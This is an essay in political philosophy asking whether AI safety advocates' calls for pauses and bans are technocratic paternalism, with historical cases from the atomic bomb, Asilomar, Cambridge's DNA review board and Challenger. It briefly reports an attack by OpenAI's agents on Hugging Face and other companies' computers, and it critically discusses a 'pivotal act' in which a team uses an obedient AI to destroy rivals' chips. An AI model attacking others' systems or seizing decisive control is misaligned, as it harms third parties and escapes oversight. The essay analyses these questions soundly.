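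Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose that Catholic doctrine is true and that the Pope knows what the laws should be. If knowledge alone conferred authority, the Pope could rightly coerce atheists, and they would have no valid complaint. Most people, including many Catholics, find this unacceptable. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund notes that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" does not improve the argument. The same objection applies to any claim that AI safety researchers have authority because of their knowledge alone.

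Estlund argues that a justification for coercing people has to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He excludes the crazy and the vicious, because if everyone had to agree, a single Nazi could block any law, but he includes many people who are simply mistaken. Expertise can therefore justify power only if all qualified people could accept the claim to expertise, and Estlund doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would meet that standard.

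Estlund still wants decisions to be good. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could settle its laws by tossing a coin, since no one would have more influence over the result than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because the jurors reached it by a procedure that tends to find the truth and that people can accept without first agreeing on who is wise. He thinks democratic laws bind citizens for the same reason, within limits.

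Caplan replies in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too. If a panel of economists stops the majority from imposing a tariff, he argues, the panel is mostly protecting consumers from the majority. Commanding others because one knows better may be arrogant, but doing so without knowing better is surely more so.

Estlund replies in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that there can be legitimate bosses, but that knowing best is not enough to make someone one of them. Caplan responds in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory claim than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming the democracy it is supposed to justify. The suspicion has some force, since the test's result depends heavily on who decides which views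 count as qualified. In another paper, Estlund himself says that the case for rule by the wise needs an answer "clearer and more powerful than what we have so far".

*Authority and Expertise* makes a separate argument that does not depend on the list. It makes sense for people to follow an expert's orders only if they can tell who the expert is and what the orders require. In a divided society, citizens will often have reason to trust different experts, or none, so no single expert has authority over them all. This argument applies well to AI, because a voter who cannot follow the technical dispute between Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun is also badly placed to judge which of them to obey.

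Estlund's point applies to both sides, though each remains free to warn and to persuade. Being right that nobody should build superintelligence yet would not entitle Bengio to stop anyone by force, and OpenAI would not be entitled to expose humanity to the risk of building AI just because Sam Altman was right that it will greatly benefit humanity.

### A disagreement that no expert can settle

Moral judgements can be hard to spot in a calculation. Suppose experts agree that at the present pace there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive, and that a delay would lower the chance to 4 per cent. The delay would save 80 million lives on average, which is 1 per cent of 8 billion. The experts also agree that it would hold up medical research, and that 30 million people would die who would otherwise have been cured.

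Ana and Ben accept all these numbers, but Ana counts all deaths equally, while Ben gives three times as much weight to a death caused by a late cure.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths that the delay prevents | 80 million | 80 million |
| Deaths from later cures | 30 million | 30 million, weighted as 90 million |
| Balance | 50 million in favour of the delay | 10 million against the delay |

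Ben may understand the figures and care about the deaths on both sides, but give more weight to the 30 million because he thinks they are close to certain and would follow from a deliberate policy. The 80 million is an average. The delay has only a one in a hundred chance of preventing extinction, and otherwise the patients die and nobody else is saved. Ana can answer that the victims of extinction would be just as dead, and that carrying on is also a deliberate policy. They cannot settle which of them is right by doing more research on AI.

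Better technical estimates could still end the disagreement in practice. Ana supports any delay that lowers the risk by more than 0.375 percentage points, and Ben needs 1.125 points. If new evidence showed that the delay would lower the risk by 2 points, both would support it, and at 0.2 points both would oppose it. Experts can settle the matter when the evidence clearly puts the reduction above or below both thresholds, but not when it falls between them.

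The answer depends heavily on whose lives count. A third person, Cleo, agrees with Ben about the patients but also counts 800 billion future people who will exist only if humanity survives. For her, the delay saves more than 8 billion lives on average, and she would support it even if it lowered the risk by just over a hundredth of a percentage point. An adviser who reports only that the benefits outweigh the harms has already chosen between Ana, Ben and Cleo, perhaps without noticing.

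In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that an expert's calculation of the probability of a disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They were mainly concerned with reassuringly small estimates, such as those of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, where the chance of a mistake in the argument can be much larger than the calculated risk. The same doubt can also affect the case for a delay. If Ana comes to believe there is a two-thirds chance that the argument for the delay is wrong and the delay would achieve nothing, the expected saving falls to about 27 million and she changes sides.

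Physicists have faced this problem outside AI. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines how scientists judged whether collider experiments might cause a disaster, and objects to letting them set the acceptable level of risk by personal criteria. A facility's managers chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists' attitudes to risk might differ from those of the public and of risk specialists. Judgments about risk can also depend on how the options are worded. Dahl describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two responses to an epidemic expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the first, but when the experimenters described the same options differently, most preferred the gamble.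 Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

### Is it technocratic, and is it paternalism?

Critics who accuse safety advocates of technocratic paternalism are making two separate complaints. A parliament that makes adults wear seat belts is paternalistic but not technocratic. A central bank that sets interest rates without asking voters is somewhat technocratic, but few people would say it is protecting borrowers from themselves.

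Advocates who petition a legislature, however confidently, leave the decision with citizens and their representatives, but some of their proposals would give experts a share in it. The 2025 superintelligence statement makes a scientific consensus one condition for lifting the ban, and Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company. His example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has ties to effective altruism. In *Who Paces the AI Frontier?*, an essay for the religious magazine First Things, Harmon (2026) sees the merit of outside scrutiny but asks who sets the evaluators' remit, who hears challenges to their judgements, and "by what authority" they hold the job. These are good questions, and all of them can have answers. An inspector who works under a law that elected representatives can amend is a public servant, even if only specialists could do the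 work.

Paternalism requires interfering with people's choices, and a ban on superintelligence clearly does so, since it stops companies from building something and customers from buying it. A company that holds back its own model interferes much less. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain the difference with an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The assistant does not coerce a user who can easily switch to another one or go to the butcher, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce its customers. A worldwide ban would remove such alternatives, though extinction would remove them too.

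The developers' lack of consent to a ban does little to show that it would be illegitimate. Estlund points out that most people never consented to the state that governs them either, and he thinks an acceptable democratic procedure can justify a law without their individual agreement. If Congress banned superintelligence, people who voted for the other side would still have had a say, whereas a ban imposed by a committee of researchers would exclude everyone else from the decision.

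The charge of paternalism fails in most cases, because restraints on AI developers are usually meant to protect third parties from being killed by someone else's experiment, not to protect the developers themselves. Similarly, a government that stops a factory from poisoning a river is not doing so for the sake of the owner's health. A law restraining AI developers may still be excessive or rest on bad evidence, and patients who would die waiting for cures have a serious objection to it, but they are objecting that the law harms them, not that it treats them like children.

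Some actions by safety advocates would be paternalistic. Suppose an incurably ill man would gladly accept a 5 per cent risk of death for a chance of a cure. Stopping him would be paternalistic if the risk were his alone, but his neighbours and their children would share a risk of extinction. Now suppose that a large and well-informed majority votes to accept that risk, and an expert body overrules the vote because it thinks these voters have misjudged their own interests. The experts would be acting paternalistically towards the majority. They could say, following Caplan, that they are protecting the minority who voted no. This is a better reason, if it is their actual reason, but they would still have to explain who appointed them to protect that minority.

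Withholding information is often paternalistic too. An official who conceals a frightening forecast to prevent panic has decided that adults cannot cope with the truth. Keeping the recipe for a dangerous pathogen secret is different because it protects other people from whoever might use it. Secrecy also undermines democracy, because voters cannot accept or refuse a risk nobody has told them about. Dahl also argues for letting people make mistakes in public affairs, as in private ones, because guardians who prevented those mistakes would also prevent people from learning from them.

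### Three versions of the charge

The most careful version of this argument comes from two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines the hope that humans will give rise to better, posthuman beings, the view that one should maximise total well-being, and the belief that effects on the far future usually matter most. Cremer and Kemp do not claim to refute any of these ideas, but they object that the few people who hold them influence the policies that everyone else would live under.

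Cremer and Kemp show how the philosophy shapes the definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to found the field, counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached technological maturity. By that standard, a billion years of sustainable and equal societies without major technical progress would be the same kind of disaster as extinction by nuclear war. Later, broader definitions refer to the loss of humanity's "potential", but someone still has to decide what that potential is. People with very different values agree that extinction would be bad, so Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the risk of it separately from the question of which futures are worth having. Cleo's calculation is a mild example of what they fear. In a passage they quote, Bostrom multiplies a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future lives by a minute reduction in risk, and the result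 outweighs a hundred billion times a billion human lives.

Cremer and Kemp's political argument is that larger threats make extraordinary powers easier to justify, and no threat is larger than extinction. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions became a foundation for lasting surveillance. Cremer and Kemp call this reaction to threats the "stomp reflex". They cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation does not prove that the powers caused the deaths. The nuclear precedent is more persuasive, because fear of sudden attack did help to put the decision to launch in one person's hands.

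In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise existential-risk researchers for being too ready to assume that nobody can stop a dangerous technology. They fault Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for ranking AI as the greatest risk of the century and then recommending research on safe AI instead of moratoria or surveys of citizens. Since then, the pause letter has called for a moratorium, and the superintelligence statement has called for a ban that would last until the public agrees to lift it. The safety movement has moved some way towards its critics, although the demand for a ban still came from its organisers and not from an assembly of citizens. Cremer wrote in a forum post, also titled *Democratising Risk*, that she and Kemp had lost friends and mentors over the paper, partly in disagreements about whether to publish it.

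James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that the people who build AI have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", burdened with terrible knowledge. He says they warn of a catastrophe and then present themselves as the only ones able to prevent it, a role that conveniently requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated power. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people who believe humanity's fate depends on their winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do on the way. He gives the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example.

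This is a powerful objection to people who say that AI may kill everyone and that they should therefore build it first. It is much weaker against people who want nobody to build it, because a campaigner who got superintelligence banned would not gain control of it. O'Sullivan's point about regulation also fits some executives better than others, since Amodei has asked for more regulation, though Reason magazine dismissed that as self-serving.

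Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and businesses, makes the bluntest version of this argument. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press on 14 September, Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He writes that Lenin invented the idea of a vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries with privileged insight into humanity's future and a special right to make others comply. He calls effective altruists who warn of doom "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age" and says they expect to chart the technology's future while everyone else obeys.

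The comparison has some basis. Dahl also listed Lenin's party among those who have claimed a right to guardianship, because it justified its power by its special knowledge of the laws of history. Some advocates do claim to see the future more clearly than the public, and do want laws that would bind people who disagree. But the second half of Sankar's definition is what made Lenin dangerous. The Bolsheviks took power by force and banned their rivals, and no one could vote them out. People in a democracy sign letters to Congress when they have no special right to make others comply. To support the criticism, Sankar would need evidence that advocates were bypassing elected governments. Wanting to restrict a technology is not such evidence, because environmental campaigners want that too, and it doesn't make them Leninists.

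Techdirt makes the same charge against the other side, comparing "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, to Marxists who declared the revolution inevitable and so left nothing to debate. A company that tells the public superintelligence is coming whether people like it or not is also claiming privileged insight into the future and asking people to comply.

### Acting for everyone without asking

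Critics have some grounds for fearing guardians. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for instance, ordinary policing would be too slow, because a single murderous person among billions could cause catastrophe.

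According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom's answer to this danger involves global governance, preventive policing and constant surveillance of everyone. Citizens might have to wear "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones. Officials would watch the feeds with the help of AI and could send in drones or police before a crime took place. Some readers treat this as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp reject that defence because Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, then promoted the idea in a TED talk and a magazine article. They are right that he meant officials to take it seriously. But calling it his "preferred solution" goes further than the sentences they quote, which are about what it would take to survive a black ball, if there is one.

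Even on those terms, the argument is incomplete because it compares the danger of a black ball with a surveillance system that works as designed. A real system would belong to particular governments, and Cremer and Kemp note that powerful states, armed forces and technology firms are also the main creators of the most dangerous technologies. A permanent world police could itself cause the kind of irreversible loss that counts as an existential catastrophe.

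A second idea goes further, because people would act without waiting for any government. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the term "pivotal act" for a single action that would decisively end the danger. His stock example was a group using a powerful, obedient AI to destroy the specialised chips needed to build any other. He offered this to indicate how drastic the act would have to be, and said it was not the actual plan. But people around the movement did discuss whether a small, well-meaning team should do something like this on everyone's behalf.

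This would be guardianship in Dahl's full sense. The team would act on its own judgement and use force against the property of people who had broken no law, and voters could not reverse the result at the next election. The team would also commit the expert/boss fallacy, since its only credential would be that it was right.

Andrew Critch, himself an AI safety researcher, criticized the idea in a 2022 essay, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He argued, mostly on practical grounds, that if a laboratory plans to shut down all the others by force, the others have good reason to distrust it and race against it, and governments have reason to regard it as a threat. The plan therefore increases the danger it is supposed to remove. Critch also found a fallacy in the reasoning. Even if the world needs some decisive change to survive advanced AI, it does not follow that one group has to bring it about in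 a single act, since many institutions acting openly could produce the same change together.

Defenders of pivotal acts can argue that many institutions acting openly may fail, and that legitimacy would not help the people who died as a result. In a true emergency, with minutes to spare and no one else able to act, most people would forgive a person who broke the law to save them. But that excuse does not cover a group that spends years building the means to overrule everybody, because the group had time to ask them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since campaigned for an international agreement to halt the race. This objection does not apply to that proposal, though many others do.

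### What advocates can say back

Most advocates have a good answer to the comparison with Lenin. They have never proposed anything like a pivotal act. The pause letter, the superintelligence statement and the employees' letter on pacing all rely on governments to act, and the governments that advocates can most easily influence are elected. Officials can refuse, as President Trump did after Amodei's essay, and voters can remove officials who agree.

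It is a less complete answer to people in other countries, who have no vote on an American law. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* likewise argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people everywhere.

Advocates can also point out that leaving AI companies alone is not a neutral choice. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a company's product will kill everyone, nobody can avoid that risk by not buying it. Critics who object only to the campaigners are therefore failing to apply Estlund's question to the companies, which impose the risk. If the danger is imaginary, the companies are imposing much less on everyone, so the political argument depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. But neither the companies nor the advocates can be the sole judges of whether the danger is real.

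### Dividing the work

If experts are better at estimating the effects of a policy but have no special claim to decide how much those effects matter, the obvious solution is to divide the work. In Ana and Ben's case, experts would estimate the 5 per cent, the 4 per cent and the 30 million. Citizens or their representatives would decide how much each kind of death should count, and could also decide how sure the experts must be before anyone acts on the estimates.

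Steingrüber and Baum set out several ways to divide decisions between experts and the public for a related problem, the choice of values that an AI system should follow. One is to leave some decisions to experts and others to the public. Another is to divide up the steps within each decision: finding the relevant considerations, judging their strength, and combining them into a verdict. The two groups can also share a step. Citizens might list the considerations that matter to them, and experts might then add missing ones or veto particular items. A veto would give the experts a good deal of power over the outcome, especially if no one could overturn it.

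Facts and values are hard to separate. Before experts can count harms, somebody has to decide whether to include future people, and whether to count only deaths or also the loss of freedom under a ban. If citizens join after the report is finished, they can only adjust the weights in a calculation that has already left out what they cared about. Citizens therefore need to help choose the questions at the start.

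Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to examine recommendations for reducing existential risk, and a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them before governments act. They expect better decisions as well as fairer ones, because groups whose members think differently can outperform groups of similar experts. This is true only under some conditions. Condorcet's theorem, the best known about the wisdom of crowds, assumes that voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, and Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never satisfy both conditions. A group of experts could also use the theorem in its own favour. Estlund draws the stronger reason for involving citizens from the jury. Jurors may be less expert than any of the expert witnesses they hear, but a verdict from twelve ordinary people is easier for everyone to accept than one from the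 witnesses.

Somebody must also choose the procedure, and people who dislike the outcome will ask who approved the rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, and it has no complete solution. A legislature can at least set the rules under a mandate that most citizens already recognise.

An assembly may also be too slow, since it takes months and a dangerous AI system might leave only days to respond. A legislature could prepare by authorising named officials to halt a training run for a short fixed period, with the power lapsing unless elected representatives renew it. In Dahl's terms, this would be delegation rather than guardianship, provided the power does lapse. The Patriot Act is a reason for the legislature to write the expiry date into law before an emergency begins.

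## Earlier cases: scientists who warned the public about their own work

Scientists and engineers had to share decisions about dangerous technology with the rest of society long before AI. In three especially well documented cases, people warned others about something they had helped to create: the atomic bomb from 1945, genetic engineering in the 1970s, and the space shuttle Challenger, before its launch in 1986.

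### The scientists who built the bomb

By the spring of 1945 the Manhattan Project, a secret American programme, had nearly built an atomic bomb. Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed an Interim Committee of senior officials to recommend how to use the weapon. Four physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, advised it as a Scientific Panel. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The committee rejected the idea because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value.

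Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory learned of these conclusions on 2 June and wrote a second opinion. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They asked for a hearing because they were a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that the basic physics was common knowledge, so other countries would overcome the American lead within three or four years of the bomb's first appearance. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control of the weapon required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in the desert or on a barren island.

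The Chicago group was less careful about public opinion. Because the project was secret, nobody could ask the public about the bomb. Polls had shown that Americans opposed using poison gas on Japan, and the group reasoned that it was "not at all certain" they would support using the bomb. Later in the report, the group was "certain" that the public would back every attempt to prevent the use of such weapons.

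The Scientific Panel disagreed with the Chicago group on 16 June. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They then said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. The Chicago group had said much the same about itself but given the opposite advice. The two groups disagreed mainly about how Japan's leaders and other governments would react, which knowledge of nuclear physics did not help them predict. The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June.

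Leo Szilard, a member of the Chicago group who had helped to start the project in 1939, then tried to reach the president directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it. The petition left the decision with Truman, but Szilard made a bolder claim when he sent an earlier draft to other project sites. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (Szilard, 1945), he argued that because the American people did not know about the choice, those who had worked on atomic power "represent a sample of the population" and "alone are in a position to form an opinion". Most of the signers were scientists from one laboratory, which made them a very poor sample of the population.

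It is not even clear what the laboratory thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported a secret ballot of 150 of its staff that July:

| Preferred course | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 |
| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a chance to surrender | 39 |
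| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 |

Szilard could have cited the 72 per cent who wanted some demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use. But a "military demonstration in Japan" might well have meant bombing a target there, in which case 61 per cent had voted for an attack of some kind.

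Edward Teller, who later led the push for the hydrogen bomb, refused to sign Szilard's petition. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, wrote that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give scientists a voice in its use. He thought the people as a whole should decide, and that scientists should help them by getting the secrecy lifted. But he expected that to happen only when the military situation allowed, which was too late for the people to have a say about Japan. He also thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to inform them.

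Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Martian perspectives* that Teller changed his mind in old age. He decided that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics. Teller thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the plan. Wellerstein adds that the project put no technical effort into this. That work was the one contribution that only the scientists could have made, and it might have answered some of the Interim Committee's objections.

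Truman never saw the petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that the officials probably meant to retaliate.

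### The campaign for civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could campaign in public. In October 1945 members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, based on a draft by the Interim Committee. It would have let military officers help run atomic energy and imprisoned people for breaching secrecy. Garisto writes for the American Physical Society that scientists at the four main project sites sent delegates to Washington to lobby against it. They wanted civilian control, freer exchange of research and international control of the weapons.

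The scientists who opposed the bill didn't speak for all their colleagues. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable. The opponents also had a stake in the outcome, since many physicists thought the bill's secrecy rules threatened their whole discipline. But they won the support of organisations with large memberships. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation. After a House committee held only one day of hearings, protests led it to hold a second, at which Szilard testified.

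Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in 1946 Congress passed another that put five civilian commissioners in charge of atomic energy. The armed forces got a liaison committee, and the president could still order the commission to hand over weapons. The scientists had won civilian control through ordinary politics. They argued in public against opponents who also testified, and elected politicians decided. The scientists did not get international control. Civilian control also gave citizens little say, as Dahl was complaining by 1953.

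### Speaking as human beings

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955), which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories wrote that they were speaking "as human beings, members of the species Man", whose survival was in doubt. They asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes.

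Anyone can warn of a shared danger on that ground. The signatories also relied on expertise, writing that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", but cited no survey to support this. They made the more cautious factual claim that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. A recent test at Bikini had already shown that fallout could spread much further than people had supposed.

Russell wanted signatories from both sides of the Cold War, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. He only partly succeeded, because scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign, as History News Network reports. One signatory, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, added a reservation that any limits on national sovereignty must be "agreed by all and in the interests of all".

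The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 participants from ten countries, three of them from the Soviet Union, first met in 1957. McMaster University credits Pugwash with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though it holds Russell's papers and may overstate that role. If Pugwash did help, it was by getting scientists from hostile countries to talk to each other, which did not require anyone to accept that they represented humanity.

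### Asilomar and the question it left out

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA, often from different species. In 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that might create dangerous microbes. In February 1975, scientists and some lawyers and journalists gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where the scientists agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Riskier experiments would require stricter containment, both physical (sealed laboratories) and biological (weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, largely followed this approach in its guidelines of June 1976, which graded laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4.

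Some prominent biologists thought even this went too far. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, opposed both the pause and any declaration by the meeting, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

Critics on the left had the opposite complaint. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that participants discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should, and that nobody suggested involving the people who lived near the laboratories. The Boston branch of Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, had told the participants in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation". Berg later gave the critics some support when he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions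 on molecular biology".

The biologists also narrowed the subject. In the early 1970s people had mostly debated whether anyone should alter human beings genetically. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how the debate moved to accidents and regulation after Asilomar, and quotes a letter that Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg just before the conference. Quade reminded him that scientists such as Watson had urged the public to discuss the moral and political side. In the biologists' defence, they knew a good deal about containing microbes and had no special claim to settle the ethics of genetically altering people.

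### The Cambridge review board

Ordinary citizens had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of a crowded city. Harvard's own biologists disagreed about whether it was safe. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with the university, called public hearings in the summer of 1976. He told reporters that "a Frankenstein" could crawl out of the laboratory, according to Time's *Doomsday*, but he also sensibly asked whether the experiments would be safer in a remote P4 laboratory. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and asked for a review board.

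James Sullivan, the city manager, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had recommended a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted scientists, but Sullivan objected that the city had the problem because scientists disagreed, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life".

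None of the nine people Sullivan appointed was a research scientist. They included a nun who worked for a hospital, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a structural engineer and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes. Sullivan picked them himself, whereas a citizens' assembly today would choose its members by lottery. At least one already had a connection to the dispute. Scheffler notes that Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People.

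The board had to decide whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports, and take questions from residents. Its members cross-examined experts from both sides for five months, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Scheffler describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that expected researchers to prove their work safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

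In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions:

- P3 experiments would have to use a strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- Experiments too dangerous for a P3 laboratory would stay banned in the city.
- Laboratories would monitor their researchers' health.
- A new city committee would oversee all the work.

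The board took its rule about bacteria from a University of Michigan study, so it was choosing among experts' proposals rather than inventing its own. Dalton reported in the Harvard Crimson article *DNA, Eventually* that two leading scientists praised the board's work: George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules would have been strict enough for P4 experiments.

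Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that in February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

Some scientists resented the result. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed. Time judged the final rules only slightly stricter than the federal ones, so the board arguably achieved little through the rules themselves, but the process seems to have won some acceptance that experts' assurances had not. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge, despite its stricter rules, because "the battle […] has been fought". In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, some 200 residents came to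 question another company's plans, and the company went elsewhere. Scheffler concludes that local regulation helped the industry to grow, though both companies also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, so the rules were only part of the attraction.

The board answered a much narrower question than the one in Quade's letter. Its members wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside their charge, but insisted that the scientific establishment should not weigh the risks and benefits alone.

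### Engineers overruled

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, has compared the AI debate with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) retells the story from National Public Radio interviews with the engineers. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch, he warned his managers in a memo that the seals could fail and cause "a catastrophe of the highest order".

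On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning was for temperatures below freezing. Roger Boisjoly and four fellow engineers at Morton Thiokol argued for hours that it was too cold to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and formally recommended a delay. On a conference call, one NASA official said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board.

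Price draws a rule from this, which he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a limit taken from commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. That limit is generous in one sense, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people still means 800 deaths on average. It is also hard to apply, because aviation measures risk per flight and Price does not say whether the limit for AI would cover each new model, each year or AI development as a whole.

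One objection is that nobody can calculate such probabilities for AI. Price answers that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. A second objection is that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, and that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. This is reasonable, but it assumes that those people are experts on the question, which many critics deny.

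The rule also requires people only to take a risk seriously and doesn't specify what they should do about it. That decision was easy at Cape Canaveral because waiting for a warmer day would have had only minor downsides, but slowing AI could have major ones.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Price points out that Boisjoly's team had designed the rockets whose failure they predicted. Many leading scientists worry about AI, but in 2023 they were worrying about machines that nobody had yet built. Some of the evidence has since become more direct, and Amodei could cite a real attack by OpenAI's agents on other companies' computers when he called for a slowdown. That attack was still far less serious than human extinction, and the warnings about AI are less specific than those of the engineers, who could say exactly what would break and in what weather.

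NASA and Thiokol also had managers whose job was to assess the engineers' advice. Price found no institution that did this for AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. He concluded that the responsibility fell for the time being on everyone with influence over the debate, including the editors of *Nature*, who had dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering. But access alone did not help Boisjoly in the Challenger case, because people with a launch schedule to meet could overrule him. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would be in the same position unless they could stop a release or take their concerns to someone who could.

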